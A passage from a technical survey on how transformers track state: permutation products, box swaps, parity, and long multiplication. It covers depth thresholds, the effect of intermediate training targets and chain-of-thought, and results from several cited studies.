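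The eight-layer prefix is also the least certain of the three. He and colleagues exclude lists of 256 from the comparison because their training budget was too small at that length even for groups where order doesn't matter. The longest usable length is therefore 128, only slightly above the prefix of 110. The two eight-layer results also conflict somewhat. Networks trained on lists of 128 stayed above 90% at every position up to about 110, but those trained on lists of 64 averaged only 88.6% at their last position. One bad run out of three would be enough to explain the lower average.

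### What the networks compute

The networks with two and four layers tracked prefixes of 8 and 30 elements. Multiplying in one element per layer would have let them track only 2 and 4, and one round of pairing per layer only 4 and 16. So a layer must sometimes merge more than two products, which is possible because separate attention heads can fetch from separate positions. The prefix length is therefore not a count of sequential steps, although He and colleagues treat it as one. Multiplying 110 elements by pairing, for example, takes only seven rounds.

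Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers for direct evidence. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones to output the running product of a list of permutations. They then compared the models with four candidate algorithms:

- A sequential algorithm adds one element per layer.
- A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers whatever the length, which is possible for a solvable group such as S3, the six rearrangements of three objects.
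- An associative algorithm multiplies neighbouring blocks, so the stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer.
- A parity-associative algorithm works out early whether the product is even or odd, and finds the rest by combining blocks.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a list, which changes the answer. They then ran the model on the altered list while restoring its internal values from the original run, at one layer, for all positions up to some point. If this brings back the original answer, the restored positions carried the information needed to produce it. In an associative algorithm, information about the first element moves to the right in strides that double with each layer, so a longer stretch must be restored at deeper layers. They also trained simple classifiers to read the running product from each layer. The share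 of positions where this works should grow in proportion to depth for a sequential algorithm and double with each layer for an associative one.

The associative and parity-associative algorithms appeared across model sizes, architectures and pretraining schemes, with no sign of the other two. Because the models combine blocks of permutations, this supports the view that the input length at which they fail without chain-of-thought grows exponentially with depth.

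Which of the two algorithms a model learns depends largely on chance. This sometimes affects performance on long lists considerably, because the step that combines blocks in the parity-associative algorithm tends to be brittle. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore have different thresholds. The best of several runs is a reasonable estimate of what an architecture can learn, but a single run may well fall short of it.

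He and colleagues trained 27 four-layer networks on S5 at lengths from 16 to 128. Of these, 21 learned whether the product was even or odd and scored near 1/60. Nearly all the others scored near 1/120, the rate for a blind guess. The failure at length 16 is more surprising, because the same architecture tracks about 30 elements on A5. S5's multiplication table has 14,400 entries, four times as many as A5's, so S5 may need more training. The brittleness that Li and colleagues describe could also contribute, because networks can learn a parity shortcut on S5 but not on A5, which has no odd elements.

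On A4 × Z5, the networks find the right four candidates at least 99.9% of the time and then guess among them. He and colleagues attribute this failure to training, because constant depth is enough for this group. A proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* builds any solvable group from groups of prime order, using eight layers for each. A4 × Z5 has four such building blocks, of orders 2, 2, 3 and 5, so the construction takes 32 layers, while the trained networks had four. Four layers might be enough for long lists, but this proof doesn't show that, so the failure may be partly due to insufficient depth.

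### Training without the running product

All the thresholds in the table are for networks trained with the correct running product at every position. He and colleagues also trained networks on the final answer alone. On average, these scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the guessing baseline at every length down to 8, the shortest tested. They failed even on addition modulo 60, which the networks trained with running products learned easily.

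Networks that wrote only some of their steps had the same difficulty. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. A network that writes every second product has to multiply only two elements in each pass, far fewer than the roughly 30 that such a network can learn to multiply. Yet all of these networks stayed at the baseline, and only networks that wrote every running product succeeded. Four layers are deep enough to multiply two elements, so the failure was in learning.

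*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a comparable failure in larger networks. Its benchmark, StateBench, contains long series of assignments to a few variables, and in the hardest of four tiers the variables also swap values. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on series of 8 to 256 assignments followed by the final values, did not fully learn this tier even at the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent networks of the same size, using a design called Gated DeltaNet that updates a stored state after every token, learned those lengths perfectly, so the examples were good enough to learn from. However, the recurrent networks have an advantage because their serial depth grows with the length of the input.

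A curriculum that sorted the training examples from easy to hard, by the number of steps at which a changed value could affect the final result, slightly improved one of the two transformer types and did not help the other. In the A5 experiments of Merrill and Sabharwal, by contrast, a curriculum of increasing lengths made an infeasible problem feasible. Their networks also had a target at every position, which may be the more important difference.

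### General-purpose models on A5

A pretrained model has not seen the A5 multiplication table in the form a test uses, so the prompt has to include it. He and colleagues named the 60 elements after orientations of an object, such as "Upright-North". Their prompt gives a starting orientation, a list of rotations, and, for each rotation in the list, a line showing where it leads from each of the 60 orientations. The model has to name the final orientation.

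The tests used Qwen3 models, an open-weight family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without chain-of-thought, no model got more than six of 200 problems right at any list length from 4 to 16, where guessing would get three or four. These models therefore start failing at a length below four. With chain-of-thought, accuracy on lists of four was 12% for the smallest model, then 29%, 45% and 62% as model size increased.

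Qwen3's result of "below four" is not directly comparable with the 30 elements that a four-layer network tracks, because the two tests require different computations. The gap therefore does not show that Qwen3 makes very poor use of its depth. The trained networks hold the multiplication table in their weights and can look up any product immediately, but Qwen3 has to find each entry in the prompt. Four different rotations already require 240 entries.

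The prompt also makes pairing hard. Suppose a model has worked out g1·g2 and g3·g4. To multiply these products, it needs the line for the rotation g3·g4, but the prompt contains lines only for the rotations in the list. The model would have to build the missing line itself, for all 60 orientations. The practical alternative is to apply the rotations one after another, which makes the serial depth grow in proportion to n rather than log2 n.

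A second problem is that the models often fail with a chain of thought too, so their failures without one are weak evidence about depth. Some of the errors with a chain may come from its 2,048-token limit, since chains only began to help at 512 tokens.

As controls, He and colleagues used the same prompt and names for addition modulo 60 and for A4 × Z5, changing only the table. Direct accuracy was again at most 4%. With a chain, Qwen3-32B scored 60% and 65% on lists of four, much as it did on A5. They had expected direct answers to remain accurate on these groups, which constant-depth circuits can handle, and they report that this expectation failed. The property that puts A5 outside TC0 therefore does not explain why Qwen3's direct answers fail at four rotations.

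### Swapping four boxes

Swaps are easier to explain than rotations, and models carry them out well in writing. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* uses swaps of four letters in four boxes. Qwen3-14B gets 99.7% of 24-swap problems right when it writes the arrangement after each swap, so a failure without the steps is much better evidence about direct answering. Reasoning was off for these tests, including Qwen3's thinking mode. The table gives the direct-answer accuracy of the post-trained models, where a blind guess is right 4.2% of the time.

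| Model | 2 swaps | 4 to 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 3.7% |

Only Qwen3-14B has a 50% threshold above two swaps, and it lies between two and four, since nobody tested three. That model's score is probably a little low, because the largest models ran with their weights compressed to four bits to fit on a 16 GB graphics card, and the same compression lowered Qwen3-4B's two-swap score from 46.3% to 37.7%. Llama 3.2 3B's score of zero is below the guessing rate, which suggests trouble with the answer format.

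Blind guessing is too low a baseline for some of these scores. If the generator draws the two swaps independently, they are the same swap one time in six and cancel out, so a model that repeated the starting arrangement would score 17%. The three smallest models score below this on two swaps, so their scores may not reflect any tracking, but the scores above 40% clearly do.

On longer lists, the models show no sign of the parity shortcut that Li and colleagues found in models trained on permutations. Every problem in the set has an even number of swaps, so the final arrangement must be one of the 12 even rearrangements of the start, out of 24 possible. Guessing among those 12 would score 8.3%, double the score from guessing among all 24. The models score around 4%.

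Complexity theory doesn't explain a failure at four swaps either. The rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, so the task is in TC0 however long the list is. The group has four building blocks of prime order, so the construction that uses eight layers per block solves the task at any length with 32 layers, given idealised attention and enough precision. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers but scores at chance from four swaps on.

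A more likely explanation is that ordinary pretraining provides little training signal for a fast method of composing swaps. Li and colleagues found block-combining algorithms in pretrained models fine-tuned on permutations, so pretrained models can learn them. Fine-tuning one of the Qwen3 models on box swaps and measuring its direct-answer threshold again would test this explanation and show how much of the gap between two swaps and 30 elements is due to training.

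### Variables that swap values

StateBench extends the comparison to longer inputs, and its four tiers show which kind of update causes trouble. In the easiest tier, every variable keeps its initial value. In the second, assignments overwrite variables with new constants. In the third, updates add a constant to a variable, modulo some number. The hardest tier also includes swaps. All four versions of a problem have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, so differences in accuracy come from the type of update.

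*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models by having them choose among five possible final states. Both do well on the easiest tier and reach about 90% accuracy when assignments only overwrite values. On the tier with swaps, both models and all the smaller ones tested perform at chance at every length, starting from 8 assignments. This fits the box-swap results, where models of similar size had fallen to chance by four swaps.

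The frontier models in the study stay accurate on much longer sequences of swaps, but they probably reasoned before answering, since the paper's main text mentions no setting that turned their reasoning off. Their accuracy on swaps falls to chance over lengths of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, and it does so over the same range when the task only adds constants to variables. A transformer can compute those running totals at constant depth, so depth can't fully explain the failure on that task.

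## Parity of a bit string

A string of zeros and ones has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, and even parity otherwise. The string 101101 contains four ones, so its parity is even. Flipping any one of its six bits adds or removes a one, which makes the parity odd. A network that ignores even one bit therefore scores 50% on random strings, the same as guessing.

Theorists measure this dependence by average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, the highest possible value. The majority function, which tests whether more than half the bits are ones, also depends on every bit, but a flip changes its answer only when the count is close to a tie, so its average sensitivity on 100 bits is about 8.

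Parity is also the simplest permutation product. If each 1 swaps two objects and each 0 leaves them alone, the objects end up swapped exactly when the parity is odd. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so the number of 1s is enough to determine the result, unlike in an A5 product, where order matters.

### Counting the ones

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer for parity that uses the same idea as a feedforward network Rumelhart and colleagues designed in 1986. The 1986 network tests whether the number of ones, k, is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n, the length of the string. Each test gives 1 if true and 0 if false. For 101101, k is 4, so the first four tests give 1 and the last two give 0. The network then adds the results of the odd-numbered tests and subtracts the results of the even-numbered tests. Here the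 total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, which means even. If the second bit flips, k becomes 5 and the total becomes 1, which means odd.

This design needs n comparison units, so a given network works only up to a fixed length. Chiang and Cholak's transformer uses the positions of the string for the comparisons instead, and it has two layers, two attention heads and nine numbers per position at every length. In the first layer, attention averages over the string, which gives every position the share of ones. Each position then compares the number of ones with its own position number, and only one position matches. For 101101, which has four ones, that is position 4. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if the matching position is odd and negative if it is even. The network correctly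 classified all the random strings of 1 to 1,000 bits that Chiang and Cholak tested.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that two layers are the minimum for a transformer that computes parity at every length. In a one-layer transformer, each head computes a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits, and the output depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree does not grow with the string length n. The average sensitivity of such a function grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors, so on long strings it is lower than parity's, which is n.

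For any fixed input length n, though, one layer can compute parity if it is wide enough. Attention computes the fraction of ones, and a feedforward network with about n hidden units can map that fraction to even or odd. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units per layer, so one layer of that size could handle about 3,000 bits by this method if its arithmetic were precise enough.

Numerical precision can be the tighter limit. Between 0.5 and 1, half-precision numbers are 1/2,048 apart, and numbers in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, are 1/256 apart. A network that stores the share of ones as a single number can therefore distinguish neighbouring counts only in strings of up to about 2,048 bits in half precision and 256 bits in bfloat16. It could handle longer strings by spreading the count over several numbers. For a 50-bit string, either format can distinguish all 51 possible counts.

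### What the impossibility results assume

The claim that transformers cannot compute parity goes back to Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Hahn proved one result for hard attention and another for soft attention, and neither conflicts with the counting network.

Under hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn shows that one can fix a small share of the bits, chosen so that the heads attend to them, and leave the rest free (90% of the string, for example), so that the output depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with n. On a long enough string, some free bit then has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the network must be wrong for one of its two values. The proof makes no assumption about activation functions or the size of the weights, but it requires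 hard attention and a network that stays the same size as n grows. Language models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions and can therefore compute the average that counting needs.

In Chiang and Cholak's restatement of the result for soft attention, changing one input symbol changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. This assumes that the functions applied at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that they magnify differences by at most a bounded factor.

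The result limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. With the free constant in Chiang and Cholak's construction set to 1, the network assigns a 49.3% probability of odd parity to 101101, which has even parity. Flipping the second bit makes the parity odd and raises the probability to 50.9%. For a 999-bit string with odd parity, the probability is about 50.00004%. The network is always right if it outputs the more likely answer, but at this length, sampling from its probabilities is barely better than guessing.

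Layer normalization can remove even this limit on confidence. It rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread, and in its original form it can magnify an arbitrarily small difference. Chiang and Cholak prove that a network with this form of normalization can be as confident as desired at any length. Practical implementations add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, which limits the magnification. In Chiang and Cholak's tests with this constant, confidence still fell as length increased.

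A hard-attention transformer of fixed size fails at parity on long enough strings, and so does any fixed-depth transformer whose number of bits per value stays constant as the string length n grows. But a transformer with soft attention and enough precision can compute parity exactly at every length.

Chiang and Cholak's network differs from a real language model in that its position values depend on the length of the string and every position has to attend to the whole string, whereas positions in a decoder cannot attend to later ones. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on length with a three-layer construction, but every position still has to attend to the whole string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) gave a four-layer version that also works in a decoder, with ordinary soft attention and no layer normalization. Its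 last position concentrates its attention on position k, which stores a plus sign if k is even and a minus if odd.

One of this version's position values is the tenth power of the position number. At position 100 this is 10^20, far above the half-precision maximum of 65,504. The construction shows what decoders can express, but training is unlikely to produce it.

### Why training misses the solution

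Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer on parity. It had the same number of layers and heads and the same position values as their construction, with a width of 16. It did not learn the task, and neither did networks with many other settings. The paper does not report accuracy by input length for these runs.

To see why, they started from the exact solution and varied the one weight that computes the share of ones, and accuracy swung rapidly up and down. This is expected, because on a string with 500 ones, raising the weight by 0.2% changes the computed count from 500 to 501 and reverses the answer. Gradient descent improves weights by following the local slope of the error, which here leads to the solution only when the weight starts very close to it.

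Circuit classes can't explain the failure, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out, because parity is in TC0. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that the problem is not specific to the counting solution. They measure how much a network's output changes when all its weights move a short distance ρ in a random direction:

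sharpness = average of (T_(θ+Δ)(x) − T_θ(x))², with Δ of length ρ.

Here T_θ(x) is the network's output for string x with weights θ, and the average is over all strings and all directions. The two answers are coded as 1 and −1. For any network that computes parity exactly and is wide relative to its depth, sharpness on long strings approaches or exceeds 1, however small ρ is. Sharpness would be 1 if the disturbed network output 0, halfway between the two answers, on every string.

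The cause is again that single bits have little influence. Flipping one bit makes a difference of order 1/n, and to turn that into a full change of answer, the network needs either large weights or strong magnification in layer normalization. For parity, this requirement grows with n. Small changes to the weights then disturb the magnification, and the network loses most of its sensitivity. For functions such as majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as √n, the requirement does not grow on average.

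Hahn and Rofin trained separate networks for each length from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and two even less sensitive functions, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

The theorem describes the limit of very long strings, so it does not give a size threshold. Hahn and Rofin also note that it covers only encoders, in which every position attends to the whole string, and that it describes the error landscape but not how training moves through it.

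Writing intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first i bits at step i, each step combines one new bit with the previous result, so its sensitivity does not depend on the string's length. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low at lengths around 300 when the network wrote these steps.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses sharpness to bound a transformer's error on new strings. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits, and the bound rises with the number of subsets in the sum and the size of the largest. Parity of the whole string needs only one subset, but that subset contains all n bits. The reported bound for parity grows exponentially with n for direct answers and only linearly with chain-of-thought.

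These are upper bounds on error, so the exponential one does not prove that direct answering needs exponentially many training examples. They can also be very loose. For a much easier function, built from ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the fully analytic bound becomes informative only at about 2 × 10^9 training examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of possible 20-bit strings. A version that estimates one term by experiment becomes informative at 8,192 examples. Both versions assume that the trained network's weights are no larger, and its minimum no sharper, than those of a hand-built network. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's tests, weight size and sharpness were both about a hundred times lower in the trained networks.

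### Lengths that trained networks reach

Networks trained only on final answers can learn parity for short strings. Hahn and Rofin track how the error falls during training on 25-bit strings, averaged over 39 networks that learned parity. There are about 34 million such strings, so a small network is unlikely to have memorized them. Hahn and Rofin wanted to study networks that compute parity, so they discarded runs that did not learn it. Their results therefore show that parity is learnable at 25 bits, but not how often training succeeds.

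In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) trained two-layer networks in the style of GPT-2 with four heads per layer. Networks trained on final answers alone did not succeed at any length from 20 to 300 bits, and learned only when given "hints", which are extra targets for intermediate results. London and Kanade then compared a causal network, which reads the string as a decoder does, an unmasked network, and a causal network that received n blank "pause" tokens after the string. Blank tokens carry no information, but the network processes them in the same forward pass and can use their positions for calculations.

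| Network | Hints during training | Accuracy on parity |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Parity of the string up to each position | Down to chance by 100 bits |
| Unmasked | Whether the count reaches 1, 2, …, n | Nearly perfect until 200 bits |
| Causal with n blank tokens | Whether the count reaches 1, 2, …, n | Better than the unmasked network |
| Any of these | None | Chance at every length |

London and Kanade attribute the gain to the number of positions that can attend to the whole string. The standard two-step calculation needs n comparisons of the full count, but in a causal network only the last position can attend to every bit. Each blank token comes after the string, so it can make one of the comparisons.

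The hints could account for part of the difference. A running parity is a parity problem at every position, as sensitive as the final answer. Whether the count reaches a given number is at most as sensitive as majority, which transformers learn well. The networks with blank tokens therefore had easier intermediate targets as well as more positions for computation. A closer comparison would train the plain causal network to output all n comparisons at its last position.

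London and Kanade write that two-layer causal transformers "appear unable" to learn parity without pause tokens, which fairly describes their runs. But a single layer with about 100 hidden units can compute the parity of 100 bits from the number of ones, so 100 bits is not a limit on what such a network can express.

Results on a related task also suggest that training can get further. Small transformers trained by He and colleagues learned to add lists of up to 128 numbers modulo 60, with the correct running total as a target at every position. The sum modulo 60 is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd numbers, so these networks had to solve a parity problem, and they did so without blank tokens. The two studies differ in architecture and training, and neither tested which difference mattered.

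Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that even when transformers were trained from scratch to write out parity calculations, they did not generalize to calculations longer than those in training. Labelling positions with unique markers and recording changes of value helped on the paper's tasks, which also included permutations and logical formulas.

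### General-purpose models

All these direct-answer measurements come from networks trained specifically for parity, so any parity threshold extrapolated from them to a general-purpose model of 2025 or 2026 would be a guess. Kraus and colleagues test pretrained models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but they study how to format inputs and written steps.

A measurement of the string length at which a model fails is useful only if it reports how the tokenizer splits the string. If each token holds three bits, the model can memorize the parity of each of the eight possible tokens and then has only one result per token to combine. A threshold of 12 bits in this format is comparable to a threshold of four bits when every bit has its own token.

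The guessing baseline is 1/2 only if ones and zeros are equally likely. If each bit is a one with probability p, the chance of odd parity is

(1 − (1 − 2p)^n) / 2.

With p = 0.1 and five bits, this is 34%, so a model that always answers "even" scores 66%.

A separate test that asks for the number of ones would also help. A model that usually miscounts by one gets most parities wrong, even though its counts are nearly right. If the counts are right but the parities are still at chance, the model has trouble telling whether the count is odd or even.

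## Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication of 1234 by 5678 starts with 16 products, one for each pairing of a digit from the first number with a digit from the second. If places are counted from the right starting at zero, the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other goes in column i + j. Column 2, for example, contains 4 × 6, 3 × 7 and 2 × 8, which add up to 61. The columns are then added from right to left. The last digit of each total becomes a digit of the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column.

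| Column | Small products | Sum | Sum plus carry | Answer digit | Carry to next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7, 3×8 | 52 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4×6, 3×7, 2×8 | 61 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5, 3×6, 2×7, 1×8 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5, 2×6, 1×7 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5, 1×6 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the answer digits give 7,006,652. If s_k is the sum of the small products in column k, the column's total t_k and its answer digit c_k are

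t_k = s_k + ⌊t_(k−1) / 10⌋ and c_k = t_k mod 10,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Some products of four-digit numbers have an eighth digit, in column 7, which consists only of a carry and is 0 here.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

The digit in column k of the answer can depend on every product of two digits in columns 0 to k, because a change in any of them can alter a carry. For two four-digit numbers, that is 1 product for column 0, 3 for column 1, then 6, 10, 13, 15 and all 16 for column 6.

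Rounding is usually enough to find the leading digit, although by this count it should be the hardest. For example, 592 × 392 is roughly 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with 2, as does the exact answer, 232,064. The last digit is also easy, because it needs only one small product.

Neither shortcut works for a middle digit, because calculating it requires the exact sum of the longest columns and the exact carry from the columns before them. For example, replacing the 2 in 1234 × 5678 with a 3 changes the product from 7,006,652 to 7,574,452. The four middle digits change, while the first digit and the last two stay the same.

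Rounding the factors can give the wrong first digit when the product is close to a value where that digit changes. 3162 × 3162 is 9,998,244, but 3162 × 3163 is 10,001,406, so changing the last digit of one factor changes the first digit of the product. Rounding both factors of 1234 × 5678 to three digits gives 6,986,400, but the exact product is 7,006,652.

The difficulty therefore depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. In the usual order, the first token is the leading digit, and the model has to work out every carry that could affect it before writing anything. If the model writes the lowest digit first, it needs only 4 × 8 for the first token and can use the digits it has already written for later ones.

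Those digits replace much of the carry chain, so an answer of several tokens partly serves as written steps. For example, the digit in column 4 depends on the carry out of column 3. The small products in column 3 add up to 60, and the digit already written there is 6, so the carry into column 3 must end in 6. Column 2 sums to 61, and for four-digit numbers its own incoming carry is at most 17, so it can only carry 6 or 7 into column 3, and the carry must be 6. Column 3 therefore totals 66 and carries 6 into column 4. For four-digit numbers, three columns and one written digit are always enough to find the next digit.

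### Training on answers alone

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with every number written lowest digit first. A network with two layers and four attention heads got about 1% of the answers and about 81% of the individual digits right, an average of one and a half wrong digits per eight-digit answer. Training for 60 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

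According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the network quickly learned columns 0, 1 and 7, and later column 2, but never learned the middle columns, 3 to 6. It still did better than chance on them. If the other four digits were always right, a digit-level accuracy of 81% implies that the middle four were right about 62% of the time on average, compared with 10% for a random digit. But the error on them stopped falling, even though they were the only digits left to improve. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

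They also conclude that a larger model doesn't solve the problem. That holds for their data, but 80,800 examples are only 0.1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model that also has 12 layers, on 808,000 products without written steps. It reached 29% on four-digit factors. The paper also lists results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, which reached 80% with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion. The 1% figure therefore applies to one training setup, and accuracy at four digits can be far higher with other data and models.

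### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng and colleagues then changed the training method but kept the architecture. Their method, implicit chain-of-thought, starts with a model that writes out its working. For 12 × 34, it writes 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408, with the digits of each number reversed. They then remove the first few tokens of the working, train the model until it no longer needs them, and remove a few more. By the end, the model writes the answer immediately after the question.

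Each removal changes the task abruptly, which made training unstable. To counter this, Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics on the gradients after every removal. They also removed a few extra tokens at random about 2% of the time, so that the model had already trained on examples from the next stage before it began. On seven-digit factors, leaving out either measure lowered accuracy, as did removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

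The table shows the share of exactly correct answers. GPT-4, which they tested without any training, received five worked examples in its prompt.

| Model and method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers alone | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
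| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, direct answers | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on its training, the same 12-layer architecture has a 50% threshold below four digits or above nine. For nine-digit factors, the model learned to answer without writing out 246 tokens of working.

With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps. When it still wrote out some of them, it scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's capacity. Training could also be a factor, since accuracy was higher at nine digits than at seven, which a capacity limit alone would not produce. They also mention an arithmetic-specific method that let GPT-2 Small multiply 14-digit numbers.

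### Attention trees

Bai and colleagues applied implicit chain-of-thought to their two-layer network, and it got every four-digit test problem right. This let them compare two networks with the same architecture, only one of which could multiply.

In the successful network, the first layer forms the small products. At each position, an attention head attends to two digits, one from each factor, and the position stores a combination of them. The second layer collects these combinations when the network is about to write an answer digit. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree because each answer digit draws on a few positions, and each of those draws on pairs of digits.

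To compute column 2 of 1234 × 5678, the tree needs 4 × 6, 3 × 7 and 2 × 8, plus the carry from columns 0 and 1. At the position of the 6 in 5678, one first-layer head attends to 3 and 7 and another to 4 and 6. At the position of the 8, heads attend to 2 and 8. The network stores the two products of column 1 at the position of the first answer digit. Second-layer heads then read from all three positions. A model that had to answer in a single token would not have the answer-digit position to use for storage.

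Two tests support this account. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the successful network, the effects followed the column structure, while the network trained on answers alone lacked some of the links between early digits of the factors and the middle digits of the answer. They also estimated the column total t_k from the second layer with a linear formula, and the error was much smaller for the successful network.

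This suggested a simpler cure. Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer network on answers alone but added a second target. At each answer position, two of its second-layer heads had to predict the column total, which for 1234 × 5678 means 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0. With z_k as the prediction, the training loss was

L = L_answer + λ · (1/8) · Σ (z_k − t_k)²,

averaged over the two heads, where λ sets the weight of the extra term. This network reached 99% without ever seeing a written step.

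The result matches those for permutations and parity, where networks also failed when trained only on final answers but learned once they had intermediate targets. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their extra target is specific to multiplication. Using the method on another task requires knowing the useful intermediate value in advance.

### Is the long-range dependency a mirage?

Bai and colleagues argue that models fail because a middle digit of the product depends on many digits far apart in the input, and ordinary training does not teach them these long-range dependencies. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring columns, so Wei attributes the long range to writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers.

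Wei supports this with a construction for binary numbers. It places the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other at row i and column j of a grid. At every step, each value moves diagonally towards the first column, where values for the same binary place add up and pass on carries. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours. A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one local rule to all cells, learned the rule with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the 50 pairs tested at each large size.

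The construction shows that multiplication has a simple local rule that a network can learn and then apply at any length. A middle digit of the product still depends on just as many inputs, and rearranging them only changes how far the information has to travel. The automaton covers the distance by taking more steps, about n + 2 for n-bit numbers and 4,106 for the longest. Its serial depth therefore grows with the input, as it does when a model writes out its working, so its success is weak evidence that a model could answer directly. The grid also supplies all the small products at the start, which the two-layer network had to compute.

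Wei trained three small transformers on the same grid, and all of them failed on numbers longer than those in training, so layout alone was not enough for them either. According to Wei, they learned single steps perfectly but could not repeat them reliably. There is some reason to doubt this comparison, because Wei reports perfect single-step accuracy for every alternative model, including one that sees only one cell at a time. Such a model can't predict a value that arrives from a neighbouring cell.

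The best evidence for Bai and colleagues' view is the network trained with the extra target. It had the same two layers, line of digits and number of passes as the failing network, but its accuracy was 99% instead of 1%. Wei groups this result with methods that give a model more steps, but the extra target adds no steps. If the layout were the obstacle at four digits, changing only the training signal should not have removed it.

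Wei's case is stronger on generalizing to other lengths. The networks of Bai and of Deng multiply numbers of the length they trained on, and Wei objects that a network that succeeds at a fixed length still has not learned the general rule. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity at fixed lengths, and cites work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit factors from 0% to 99.9% with reversed output, more depth, a curriculum and balanced examples. The two diagnoses therefore mostly address different questions. A size threshold concerns accuracy at a given length, where the evidence favours the training explanation.

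### Thresholds of general-purpose models

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested three open-weight models without chain-of-thought. It measured the probability each model gave to the correct digit, averaged over runs with random parts of the network switched off. For Llama 2 13B, that probability was 0.86 for the first digit of a product of five-digit numbers and 0.13 for the last. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the factors, yet its probability fell as the factors grew, from 0.78 at two digits to 0.40 at three and 0.29 at four.

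Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models find the first digit by rounding. The failure on the last digit probably has more to do with position than with arithmetic. For 592 × 392, both Llama models' most likely output in the sixth and last place was the end of the answer, which means they had failed to track how many digits the product has. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of five-digit products, the probability that the 13B model assigned to the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43.

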